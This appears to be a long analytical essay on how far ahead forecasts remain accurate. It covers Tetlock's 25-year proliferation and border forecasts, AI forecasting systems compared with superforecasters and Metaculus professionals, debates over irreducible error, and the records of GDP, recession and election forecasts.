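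This can happen because people ask different kinds of questions at different horizons. Suppose a website has two kinds of question, in equal numbers. Half are about close elections and open 100 days ahead. The other half ask whether a stable government will collapse, and open 1,000 days ahead. The average Brier scores might be:

| Days before the answer | Elections | Collapses | All open questions |
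|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | not yet open | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.145 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.055 |

Forecasts on both kinds of question become more accurate as the resolution date approaches. But pooling the two kinds makes forecasts look more than twice as accurate 1,000 days ahead as 100 days ahead, because only the easy questions were open that early. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

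When niplav compared whole questions, those that stayed open longer had slightly better scores on PredictionBook. Metaculus had only 557 suitable questions and showed no detectable relation. Within the same question, earlier forecasts were less accurate, as expected. On average, each extra day between forecast and resolution worsened the Brier score by about 0.003 on Metaculus and 0.002 on PredictionBook. These rates come largely from short questions and can't hold over long periods, since at 0.003 a day the score would pass its maximum of 1 within a year.

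Comparing forecasts made at different times on the same question removes differences in difficulty between questions, but it mainly measures how quickly news arrives. Forecasters also can't know how long it will be until the question is resolved, because a question such as "Will this leader fall by 2030?" closes early if the leader falls. These comparisons also can't show how accurate ten-year forecasts would be if nobody has yet scored one.

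The data from Metaculus and PredictionBook do not reliably show how far ahead forecasts become useless. niplav fitted two plausible curves to the pooled forecasts and calculated when each would come close to the score of someone who always says 50%. For Metaculus, one curve gave 3.6 years and the other 75 days. For PredictionBook, the curves gave 18 years and less than a day.

### What old forecasts can't tell us

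To avoid waiting ten years for results, Muehlhauser reviewed long-range forecasts that had already come due for Open Philanthropy, and concluded that it is hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague to score. One forecast from 1964 was that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would exist between 1971 and 1991, which could be right or wrong depending on whether wide access means thousands of users or millions. Others were precise, but later records did not measure quite the same thing. Few forecasters gave probabilities, and there was usually no simple baseline for comparison.

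Muehlhauser also commissioned a study that scored more than 400 old forecasts, and found that its scoring method could produce odd results. The study treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. A 1978 forecast that 55.2% of working-age Canadian women would be employed in 1990 was fairly close to the true figure of 58.5%, but the study marked it wrong because employment had already reached 55% in 1985. The study also scored a 1975 description of the antennas that space agencies would use in 1985 as 13 years off, because the antennas were already in place in 1972.

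To avoid these problems, a researcher has to ask precise questions, collect probabilities and then wait for the outcomes. Tetlock had done this on a small scale as a side project of *Expert Political Judgment*.

### Forecasts scored after 25 years

In 1988, 13 forecasters gave the probability that each of 21 possible nuclear powers would openly declare and test a nuclear weapon within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters did the same for a slightly different list. They also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change, through secession or otherwise. The last forecast period ended in 2022.

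Tetlock and colleagues counted people as experts if they had worked or written on the subject. That gave them four proliferation experts in 1988 and 11 in 1997, and nine experts on borders. The average Brier scores were:

| Forecast | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons:** no change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Non-experts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
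| Experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| **Borders:** no change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Non-experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

At 25 years, the proliferation experts' error was about half that of the base-rate forecast, even though that forecast used the true frequency of change, which nobody knew in advance. On borders, experts and non-experts did equally well. Both groups' error was about a third smaller than that of the base-rate forecast at five years, but only about a tenth smaller at 25.

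Brier scores are hard to compare across horizons because more changes happen in 25 years than in five, which also raises the baseline. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues therefore used AUC ("area under the curve") in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*. AUC is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen change that happened than to a randomly chosen one that did not, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

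How fast accuracy falls depends on the subject, and some subjects can still be predicted 25 years ahead. On proliferation, AUC fell only from 0.98 for 5-year forecasts to 0.97 for 25-year forecasts among proliferation experts, and from 0.93 to 0.89 among non-experts. On borders, it fell from 0.86 to 0.75 for both groups. Even non-experts' 25-year proliferation forecasts had a higher AUC than either group's 5-year border forecasts.

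The experts' lead came from distinguishing more sharply between the countries that went on to test weapons and those that never built one. On average, they gave Pakistan, North Korea and India probabilities of 71% to 75% over 25 years, while non-experts gave them 51% to 54%. Experts also gave lower probabilities than non-experts did to most of the countries that never built a weapon, including Taiwan, Japan and Saudi Arabia. One forecaster said in 1997 that many states could build a bomb but had strong reasons not to, that India and Pakistan were close to declaring that they had weapons, and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006.

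These results rest on very few events. All five "yes" answers at 25 years came from three countries, because both lists included Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues report that a lead as large as the experts' would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times, but this calculation treats 126 average scores as independent evidence. Six of those scores are for Pakistan, at three horizons in each of two years. If the experts were right about Pakistan for one good reason, the calculation counts that reason several times.

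Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 10%, so 65% of their answers were zero. They might have done better with more time and a finer scale. But Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving variables to give them a fair chance, and acknowledge that this choice may explain much of the forecasters' success.

### Extending a forecast over time

People often misjudge how quickly small risks accumulate. An independent 1% chance of nuclear war each year comes to about 63% over a century, but people who mistakenly add the yearly risks get 100%, and those who average them get 1%.

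Tetlock and colleagues tested how their forecasters adjusted probabilities for longer periods. Someone who gives a border change a 20% chance within five years, and expects the risk to stay constant, should give it a 1 − 0.8² = 36% chance within ten years and a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% chance within 25. Forecasts differed from this rule by eight percentage points on average, and from simply adding up the five-year probabilities by ten. Most people who gave a five-year probability of 10% or more raised it too little for the longer periods. Proliferation experts came closest to the rule.

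Forecasters can be right to depart from the rule, because risks can change. For example, a forecaster who expects a peace treaty in ten years should let the total probability rise more slowly after that. But a forecaster with no such reason can improve a long-range forecast by arithmetic alone.

Combining forecasts also helped most at 25 years. A method designed to pool the different facts forecasters know did best at 5 and 10 years, but a plain average did slightly better at 25. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the 25-year forecasts differed mostly because of random errors in judgment, which averaging removes. If so, a careful reasoner could have avoided some of the error in those forecasts too.

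### How much was luck

History ran only once, so a forecaster can look good because an unlikely disaster happened not to occur. Tetlock and colleagues examined this by supposing that some outcomes had been different and scoring the forecasts again.

An Iranian nuclear bomb was the only near miss that the researchers and their colleagues judged at least moderately plausible. Counting Iran as a nuclear state would have slightly increased the proliferation experts' lead, because on average they had given it a 52% chance, against 46% from non-experts. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had followed Iran, everyone would have scored much worse and the experts' lead would have shrunk but not disappeared. In the forecasts about borders, experts still had no significant lead when Quebec, Scotland or Kurdistan was counted as having seceded.

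In 1997, the proliferation experts put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5%, while non-experts put it at 13%. No such attack happened, so the experts' average Brier score for the 10-year and 25-year forecasts was 0.01, against 0.06 for non-experts (lower is better). If one had happened before 2007, the non-experts would have scored better, with 0.73 against the experts' 0.85.

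This kind of rescoring covers only the alternatives people think of afterwards, and nobody knows how likely those were. Still, it suggests that the proliferation result did not depend on one lucky escape. After 25 years without a nuclear war, we can't tell a forecaster who knew the risk was low from one who underestimated it.

### Why experts did better on bombs than on borders

Poast's *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* suggests that border disputes are easier for outsiders to understand than nuclear proliferation, which is more technical, and that people who only follow the news overestimate how easy it is to build a nuclear weapon. Consistent with this, 45% of the non-experts' proliferation forecasts with probabilities above 50% were false alarms, compared with 23% of the experts'.

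Tetlock and colleagues also summarise replies from two other political scientists, Daniel Treisman and Etel Solingen. Treisman argues that expertise helps most when events follow causes that are regular but not obvious, because everyone can predict events with obvious causes and nobody can predict them if every case is different. For example, a country needs certain technology and strong motives to build a nuclear bomb, but borders can change in many ways. He also points out that longer forecasts are sometimes easier, such as forecasts of how economic development affects democracy.

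Solingen proposes that non-experts relied too heavily on a theory popular at the time, that states in a dangerous world eventually arm themselves. This would explain why they gave higher probabilities than experts did for Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and several Middle Eastern states. But they did not do so for Germany or Iran, and most of the differences were only a few percentage points.

Poast's larger objection is that the study asked the wrong kind of question, because good theories of politics make conditional forecasts. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to instability if NATO dissolved. NATO expanded instead, and Western and Central European powers did not fight each other. Poast considers the forecast quite accurate, but it seems more correct to call it untested, because NATO never dissolved. Conditional forecasts are more useful to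 governments, but there are fewer chances to check them.

Tetlock and colleagues also fitted curves to their scores and extended them to 50 and 100 years. The curves suggest that just after the 50-year mark, border forecasts would be no better than answering 50% to every question, while the proliferation experts would still beat that baseline after a century. The baseline is reasonable for borders, because if 23% of them change in 25 years, 41% will change in 50 years at a constant rate. Forecasting that base rate would score 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. But the curves are based on only three horizons, and extending them assumes that the causes of change stay much the same, so they are weak evidence about the next century.

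### Losing to simple models

Even at short horizons, experts often fail to beat very simple methods. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues, 2023) evaluated monthly forecasts that teams of social scientists made for a year, covering measures such as life satisfaction and political polarization. On average, the teams were no more accurate than simple statistical models, such as the historical average, a straight-line trend or a "random walk", which predicts that the latest value will continue. They were also no more accurate than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public.

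Some scientists did better, including those with expertise in the subject and those who used simpler models based on past data. A gap between forecasters with the same data suggests the less accurate ones made avoidable errors. It doesn't show how much anyone could have improved on the simple models.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about threats to humanity, including nuclear war, pandemics and artificial intelligence. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions with known answers. Superforecasters and experts were nearly equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a group of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate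 than a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend.

The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts. It may have been slightly more accurate than predicting no change, but it showed no advantage over extending the trend. Many of the questions were about slow-moving variables or unlikely events that did not happen, which favored these simple rules.

Forecasters made large errors in both directions when technology changed. They underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about clean energy. In 2024, machines captured about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million tonnes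 from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. These forecasts covered only two to three years, whereas experts successfully forecast the spread of nuclear weapons over 25 years.

### Using short-range records to judge long-range forecasts

Nobody alive today can build a track record of 100-year forecasts, so it would be useful if people who forecast well over two years also forecast well over longer periods. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that experts in the 2022 tournament were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run. Four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, hardly changed either group's views.

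Forecasters' short-range records have not settled their disagreement about the risks by 2100. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, accuracy on the 38 answered questions had almost no correlation with a person's estimates of those risks. Some forecasters may still have long-range skill, because people who are accurate at short range can disagree about the distant future, and some of them may be right.

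Knowing which forecasters have been more accurate also helps little when their forecasts agree. The proliferation experts of 1997 had predicted the next 25 years better than the non-experts, but on average the two groups gave nearly the same chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat by 2047 (29% and 30%) and by 2097 (40% and 42%). The next large set of answers from the 2022 tournament is due in 2030 and will allow the first comparison of the same people's accuracy over two years and over eight.

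## How AI forecasters compare with the best humans, and how much room is left

By the end of 2026, the best AI systems could forecast about as accurately as the best humans on questions that resolve within a few months. How much further they can improve depends on how much of the remaining error is avoidable. AI will level off near the best humans' scores if those humans are already close to the limit of predictability. Continued improvement would mean that even superforecasters have been making many avoidable errors.

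Small companies have built many of the leading AI forecasters by adding research tools to general-purpose language models. Cassi AI's system, for example, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards what is irrelevant or out of date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model weighs their reasoning and gives a final probability.

### Level with superforecasters on ForecastBench

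The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing contest that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions are about data series, such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites.

*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026) reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had scores statistically indistinguishable from that of the superforecasters' median forecast. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. For the xAI and DeepMind systems, the figure was 14% to 16%. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

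AI matched the superforecasters' score within five months of a February 2026 survey, sooner than most people expected, though it has not clearly beaten that score yet. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes the survey, in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

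The results mostly concern the near future. A new system joins ForecastBench's main ranking 50 days after it submits forecasts, so its first scores come from questions that resolved within weeks.

### Professionals against bots

Metaculus, the forecasting website, has compared humans and AI more directly, by giving both the same questions in the same months. It combines the forecasts of ten professional forecasters into one team and those of the ten best bots into another. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

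100 × ln(probability the bots gave to the actual outcome / probability the professionals gave to it)

A score of zero means the teams did equally well. If the professionals gave the actual outcome a 60% chance, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 49%, and −1.25 means they gave it just over 59%. The average scores below come from Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results* and, for the latest season, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

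| Season | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The interval in the table follows from the p-value Wilson gives for the summer result. The professionals' lead of 0.26 points was far too small to distinguish from luck, but the data are also consistent with a real lead of several points for either side.

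The spring comparison used 99 questions that resolved between January and May 2026. Typical questions in that season's contest were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. The professionals did better on 64% of the shared questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. Metaculus found that the bots were behind on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02), and ahead on numerical questions (3.47). It warns against relying on these differences because there were only nine multiple-choice questions and 21 of the main numerical type.

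A contest this size can't settle which team is better when the gap is small. The spring interval implies that the standard deviation of scores across questions was about 18 points. Metaculus would need about 850 questions for a true gap of 1.25 points to be twice its standard error.

Individual professionals kept a clearer lead. Nine of the ten beat every individual bot in spring, and four did in summer. Combining more bots did not help, because the extra bots were worse. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in summer.

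In September 2026, the Hindustan Times reported that an AI had won the Metaculus Cup for the first time (*Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). The Cup is an open contest with new topical questions each week. Each season lasts about four months and has only about fifty questions, so luck has a large effect. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a bot from the company Preseen came third in the spring Cup, but Preseen's entry stood 40th partway through the summer Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) compares Cup results to exhibition matches. De Neufville works with Preseen, but had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions.

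### Objections to the comparison

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the ForecastBench result, objecting that superforecasters last took part in July 2024 while the AI systems have kept improving. The AI systems now answer different questions than the superforecasters did, so the institute that runs ForecastBench adjusts the scores for difficulty. The institute acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

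The Metaculus results largely resolve the objection about old human forecasts. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus as evidence that professionals led AI "by a large margin", but Metaculus had not yet published its spring and summer results.

Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Experiments in the Good Judgment Project found that teams do better than individuals. ForecastBench may therefore underestimate what superforecasters can do. But it compares each AI system with the median forecast of 39 superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than one person's forecast. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* suggested that this was unfair to the AI.

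The choice of questions matters more for the limits of prediction. Many ForecastBench questions concern weather, sport or finance, where an AI can quickly look up long records. Even some of the market questions are of this kind, such as whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup. Good Judgment noted early in 2026 that the longer-range questions, which need more judgment, had not yet resolved. Metaculus asks more about politics and wars, but its questions are also short-term.

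### Can anyone beat the market price?

ForecastBench shows entrants a recent market price for each market question, so a system could score well just by copying it. Good Judgment points out that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices. It also describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system predicted the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions as well as the market did. But the system's explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices.

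Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, for example, they gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s. One success like this is weak evidence, because anyone who rounds a likely event up to 100% will score slightly better than the market if it happens and far worse if it doesn't.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 ForecastBench entrants with the market price. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 did significantly worse than the price and none did significantly better. ForecastBench's own baseline models were barely more accurate than always forecasting 50% when they were not given the price. They improved greatly when they were given it, but simply copying it would have been more accurate.

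A Cassi system from May 2026 and the superforecasters' median both came close to beating the market. Either result would have been significant if it had come from the only entrant, with p-values of 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters. But with so many entrants, a few should look this good by luck. Dominus argues that correcting for the number of entrants is unnecessary for these two because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That seems right for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as its standard from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, which the institute singled out because of its high score on ForecastBench itself.

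The test was also slightly harder than Dominus suggests. ForecastBench's scores use the price on the day the forecasts were due, whereas Dominus describes a comparison with the price that entrants saw ten days earlier. The later price was more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084.

On the 57 market questions from 2024 that have resolved, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100. If the superforecasters' lead is real, some of the market's error was avoidable, even a few weeks or months ahead. But 57 questions are too few to be confident that the lead is real.

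### The case for a low ceiling

Daniel Reeves, a co-author of a 2010 study of prediction markets, argues in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* that most events people care about are roughly as hard to predict as next month's weather. He expects AI to become only slightly better than humans at forecasting. He writes that even a superintelligence could predict a match between two top teams little better than a simple rule could. In a footnote, however, he says that he means the next couple of years and that an actual superintelligence might be different.

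The 2010 study *Prediction Without Markets* compared how well markets and simple statistical models predicted American football games, baseball games and film revenues. The model for sport used only which team was playing at home and each team's win-loss record. The markets' root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) was only about 3% smaller than the model's for sport and 6% smaller for films.

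The blogger Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that leagues try to make sport unpredictable. Salary caps and rules for recruiting new players keep teams evenly matched, so even very useful information removes little of the error. Adding both teams' records to a model based only on which team was at home reduced its error by 0.8 points. Using the market reduced the error by another 0.4 points, half as much as adding information about how good the teams were.

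Alexander makes a similar point about films. The crudest model predicted that every film would earn the average of $8.1 million. The model the market had to beat also used the number of screens that would show the film and how often people had searched for it on Google. This information already distinguished small independent films from blockbusters, so the market had much less to add.

The 2010 study had already addressed part of this reply by looking separately at football games between a team that had won at least 9 of its last 16 games and one that had lost at least 9. In these games, the error was 15.1 points for the model that used only home advantage, 13.5 for the model that used both teams' records, and 13.0 for the best market. The market's advantage over the model with records therefore stayed small when the teams were less equal. But a team with nine wins in 16 is only slightly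 better than average, so many of these games may still have been close.

Alexander's other evidence comes from Metaculus. Always saying 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. Sports markets did only 0.04 better than that and Metaculus's professional forecasters did 0.13 better, which implies scores of about 0.21 and 0.12. Alexander concludes that the professionals have already removed three times as much uncertainty as would be possible if the sports results applied directly to their questions.

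This shows that Metaculus's questions are easier than football games, but it doesn't answer Reeves's main point. The 2010 study compared markets with a simple model, which is a much stronger baseline than always forecasting 50%. A rule that always predicts that governments will survive and peaceful countries will stay at peace would also do much better than 50%. A fair test would compare the professionals with a rule like that. In the 2022 existential-risk tournament, individual forecasters did no better than such rules.

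### Estimates of the remaining room

Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans. To estimate how far it could go, he uses a scale on which an average person scores 0, the best AI forecasters 30, professional superforecasters 35, and a perfect forecaster 100. Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally accurate forecasters, scores between 40 and 50. He then makes three guesses about the highest possible score:

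- **56**, if the best possible AI beats the best humans by as much as markets beat simple models in the 2010 study.
- **65**, if it beats Samotsvety by as much as Samotsvety beats professional superforecasters. With Samotsvety at 50, this is 50 + 15.
- **85**, if the best human forecasters are as far from perfect as the best human chess players. Chess programs can now beat top players after giving up the equivalent of 2.4 pawns. Alexander rounds this up to three pawns, which he says is three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster. He therefore triples the gap between Samotsvety and the professionals.

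To show what these scores mean, Alexander imagines events that a market gives a 50% chance and that do happen. He calculates that an AI scoring 56 would have given them a 54% chance on average, one scoring 65 would have given 56%, and one scoring 85 would have given 62%.

These improvements are larger than they look. Suppose the AI's probabilities q are well calibrated and average 50% across all the questions that the market puts at 50%. Events with a high q happen more often, so they count for more in the average over events that happen:

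average q for events that happen = (average of q²)/(average of q) = 0.5 + 2 × (variance of q)

An average of 54% therefore means a variance of 0.02. This could happen if the AI gave half of the events a 64% chance and the other half 36%. Its Brier score would then be 0.23, compared with the market's 0.25. An average of 62% means a variance of 0.06, which could come from forecasts of about 75% and 25%. The AI's Brier score would then be 0.19.

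The market's error on these questions would still be 76% of its current size under Alexander's highest estimate and 92% under his lowest. If these are the best possible scores, the remaining error is irreducible. Alexander and Reeves disagree less about the limits of prediction than their expectations for AI suggest, because both expect most of the uncertainty about evenly balanced questions to remain.

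Alexander acknowledges that his estimates are very rough. He guessed some of the scores with quick calculations and help from AI. The scale is also logarithmic, so equal steps don't represent equal improvements in accuracy. Samotsvety's score of 50 comes from the team's own account of its record, and a reviewer suggested that 40 would be more realistic. That change would shrink the gap between Samotsvety and the professionals from 15 points to 5 and lower the estimate of 65 to 45. Adding three times the gap to Samotsvety's score would then give 55. The same calculation with the original score of 50 gives 95, so it is not clear how Alexander reached 85.

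The comparisons themselves are also questionable. A past improvement shows how much one new method helped, not necessarily how much improvement remains. Chess is a poor guide to political forecasting because it has no hidden information or chance events, so better calculation can remove every error. Even a perfect reasoner could not remove all uncertainty about politics.

### What a plateau would show

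In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argued, in a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, that forecasts of these events have a high irreducible error and that humans are already close to it.

The results through the end of 2026 fit this prediction, but they also fit the view that AI is passing the human level and will keep improving. The bots' score against Metaculus's professionals rose by almost 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, then by only one point in summer. The summer change is too small to show whether progress has slowed.

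Alexander suggests that if AI forecasting levels off near the best humans, Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about other skills, such as persuasion. Reeves disagrees, comparing forecasting to Candy Land, a children's board game of pure luck. AI can't be better than humans at Candy Land, but it could still greatly surpass them at other things.

A plateau would not prove that forecasting had reached its limit. AI systems and human forecasters read much of the same news and see the same market prices, so both could be close to the limit for public information while someone with private polls or secret documents could still do better. AI systems also learn from human writing and may have picked up human mistakes. And a contest with a hundred questions would probably be too small to detect an AI lead of only a point or two.

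de Neufville argues that AI forecasters still have flaws that developers can fix, so they are probably below their ceiling. They can't open some web pages that people can read, and they are sometimes overconfident or make mistakes with probability. Their main advantage is that they can do a week's research in half an hour. One system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question.

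If AI forecasts plateau, researchers could also test whether missing information is holding them back by supplying better data and checking whether the forecasts improve. They can measure the limit of predictability directly in simulated worlds. AI models have so far fallen well short of the limit in those tests, but this is weak evidence about real events.

We would learn more from a clear and lasting AI lead than from a plateau. If AI beat the best humans by a wide margin on hundreds of new questions, at least that much of the human error must have been avoidable.

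Neither result would show how well anyone can forecast decades ahead. Alexander asked two AI forecasters for the chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Their estimates were 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5% to 10%. The agreement suggests that all three drew similar conclusions from similar evidence, but they could all be wrong in the same way. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers now need to learn how AI's accuracy declines on less familiar kinds of question.

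## The record of forecasts of growth, elections, wars and population

Economists, pollsters, conflict researchers and demographers have published forecasts of the same quantities for decades, and their records cover far more cases than a forecasting contest. In these records, forecasts of some quantities, such as economic growth, beat a simple baseline only months ahead, while forecasts of others beat it years ahead.

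### How to find where an economic forecast stops being useful

Suppose a country's economy grows by 0.5% in an average quarter, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. Someone who predicts 0.5% every time has an average squared error of 0.36, the variance of growth. R², the measure used in the Fragile Families Challenge, is the fraction by which a forecaster reduces that error. If the forecaster's typical error is 0.5 points one quarter ahead, R² is 1 − 0.25/0.36, or about 0.31. If the typical error reaches 0.6 points a year ahead, R² is zero, and the forecast is no better than the long-run average.

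*How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?* notes that meteorologists seldom publish forecasts beyond this horizon, while economists have had little agreed evidence on where theirs lies. Economists often publish long forecasts anyway. Since 2016, the euro area's central banks have made projections up to three years ahead, according to the Bundesbank's *The trouble with predictions* (2018).

With only a few decades of data, a forecaster can beat the average by luck. Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *How far can we forecast?*, therefore developed formal tests. A researcher starts with the shortest horizon and checks whether the squared errors are smaller than the variance by more than chance would explain. The researcher then repeats the test one quarter further ahead each time, until a forecast fails. Another version checks only whether forecasts and outcomes rise and fall together, so it can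 detect information in a biased forecast, such as one that is always a point too high.

If forecasters use their information well, their forecasts should also vary less at longer horizons, and with no information they should forecast the average. Forecasts of American inflation made in 2016 came close to this at the longest horizons, where they settled at about 2.3%. Average inflation over the period studied was 2.27%.

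### Growth and inflation

Breitung and Knüppel applied their tests to the average forecasts from Consensus Economics' surveys of professional forecasters, covering seven large economies and the euro area from 1996 to 2016. Forecasts of quarterly growth in gross domestic product (GDP) were typically informative for only one or two quarters beyond the current one. Tests based on forecast errors put the horizon at one quarter for Italy and two for France, but tests based on correlations put it at five for Italy and four for France. Those forecasts may have contained information hidden by biases that a better forecaster could have corrected.

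Inflation forecasts were typically informative up to three quarters ahead, but this required almost no foresight because forecasters in the survey predict how much prices will rise over a whole year. A year that ends three quarters from now includes the current quarter, whose price changes they already partly know.

Some price changes are predictable much earlier. Breitung and Knüppel left out periods with large changes in value-added tax in Japan and Britain, because governments usually announce such changes well in advance. When they put the Japanese periods back in, inflation forecasts for Japan were informative at least six quarters ahead, the longest horizon they tested.

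Growth over a whole calendar year can be forecast further ahead. Isiklar and Lahiri (2006), in *How far ahead can we forecast?*, studied forecasts for 18 rich countries from 1989 to 2004. Forecasters first predicted a year's growth 24 months before the year ended, then revised it every month. In most countries the forecasts hardly improved until about 18 months before the end of the year, and they improved fastest at around 13 months.

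Part of this longer horizon comes from arithmetic. Suppose output in the four quarters of last year was 100, 101, 102 and 103, an average of 101.5. If output then stays at 103 throughout this year, annual growth is still about 1.5%, even though output has not risen since the fourth quarter of last year. Anyone with last year's figures can predict that much in January without knowing anything about the months ahead.

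Isiklar and Lahiri concluded that growth forecasts have little value beyond 18 months, but this depends on the baseline. They mainly compared the forecasts with a "no change" rule, which predicts that growth will be the same as in the previous year. At 24 months, the previous year has only just begun, so the rule uses a figure that no forecaster could have known. They acknowledge that this comparison may be unfair. When they used growth from two years earlier or a ten-year average instead, the forecasts were more accurate than the baseline at every horizon in most cases. Eighteen months is therefore roughly when useful new information begins to arrive, and forecasts made earlier still have some skill.

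The tests can also miss real information. Breitung and Knüppel tried theirs on simulated data in which growth was slightly predictable at least four periods ahead. With 50 or 100 observations, the tests detected predictability that far ahead in only 1% to 3% of the simulations, and most often gave a horizon of one period. The real data had at most 79 observations, so the tests could easily have missed a weak signal three or four quarters ahead. The results also don't show why the signal is weak, since tests for chaos in economic data have not settled how much of the fluctuations comes from outside shocks.

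### Recessions

Economic forecasts are most useful just before a recession, but economists have a poor record of predicting recessions. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) examined 63 countries from 1992 to 2014 and counted any year of falling output as a recession. There were 153 recessions in 1,306 country-years, a base rate of 12%. The table shows how many of these recessions the average private forecast predicted. The last column is calculated from the other two.

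| Date of forecast | Recessions predicted, out of 153 | False alarms | Share of warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 38% |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 44% |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 76% |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 78% |

In the year before a recession, forecasters almost never predicted that output would fall. Their few warnings were still informative, because 38% of them proved correct, about three times the base rate. The International Monetary Fund's forecasts were about as accurate as the private ones.

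Counting missed recessions makes the forecasters look somewhat worse than they were. A forecaster who sees a 30% chance that output will fall by 3% and a 70% chance that it will grow by 3% should forecast growth of 1.2%. If the recession comes, that forecast counts as a miss, even though the forecaster thought a recession was more than twice as likely as usual. An and colleagues found that forecasts for recession years began to fall below the normal level around the middle of the previous year. But the size of the errors is harder to excuse, since forecasts made in April of the year before a recession were too high by almost six percentage points on average.

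At least some of this error was avoidable. Forecasters lowered their predictions in small steps, so after one cut, another was likely. A better reasoner with the same news would have made most of the change at once. Forecasters also underestimated growth in booms, by about 1.5 percentage points even in December of the boom year. An and colleagues suggest that economic models may be bad at producing large departures from normal growth. Leaving out recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis made little difference, so sudden financial panics do not explain all the failures.

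### Elections

Polls ask people how they would vote now, and researchers can compare the answers with the later result. Jennings and Wlezien's *Election Polling Errors across Time and Space* covers more than 30,000 national polls from 351 elections in 45 countries between 1942 and 2017. In polls taken 150 to 200 days before an election, a party's share differed from its share of the vote by close to four percentage points on average. The gap was about three points at 50 days and just under two on the eve of the election.

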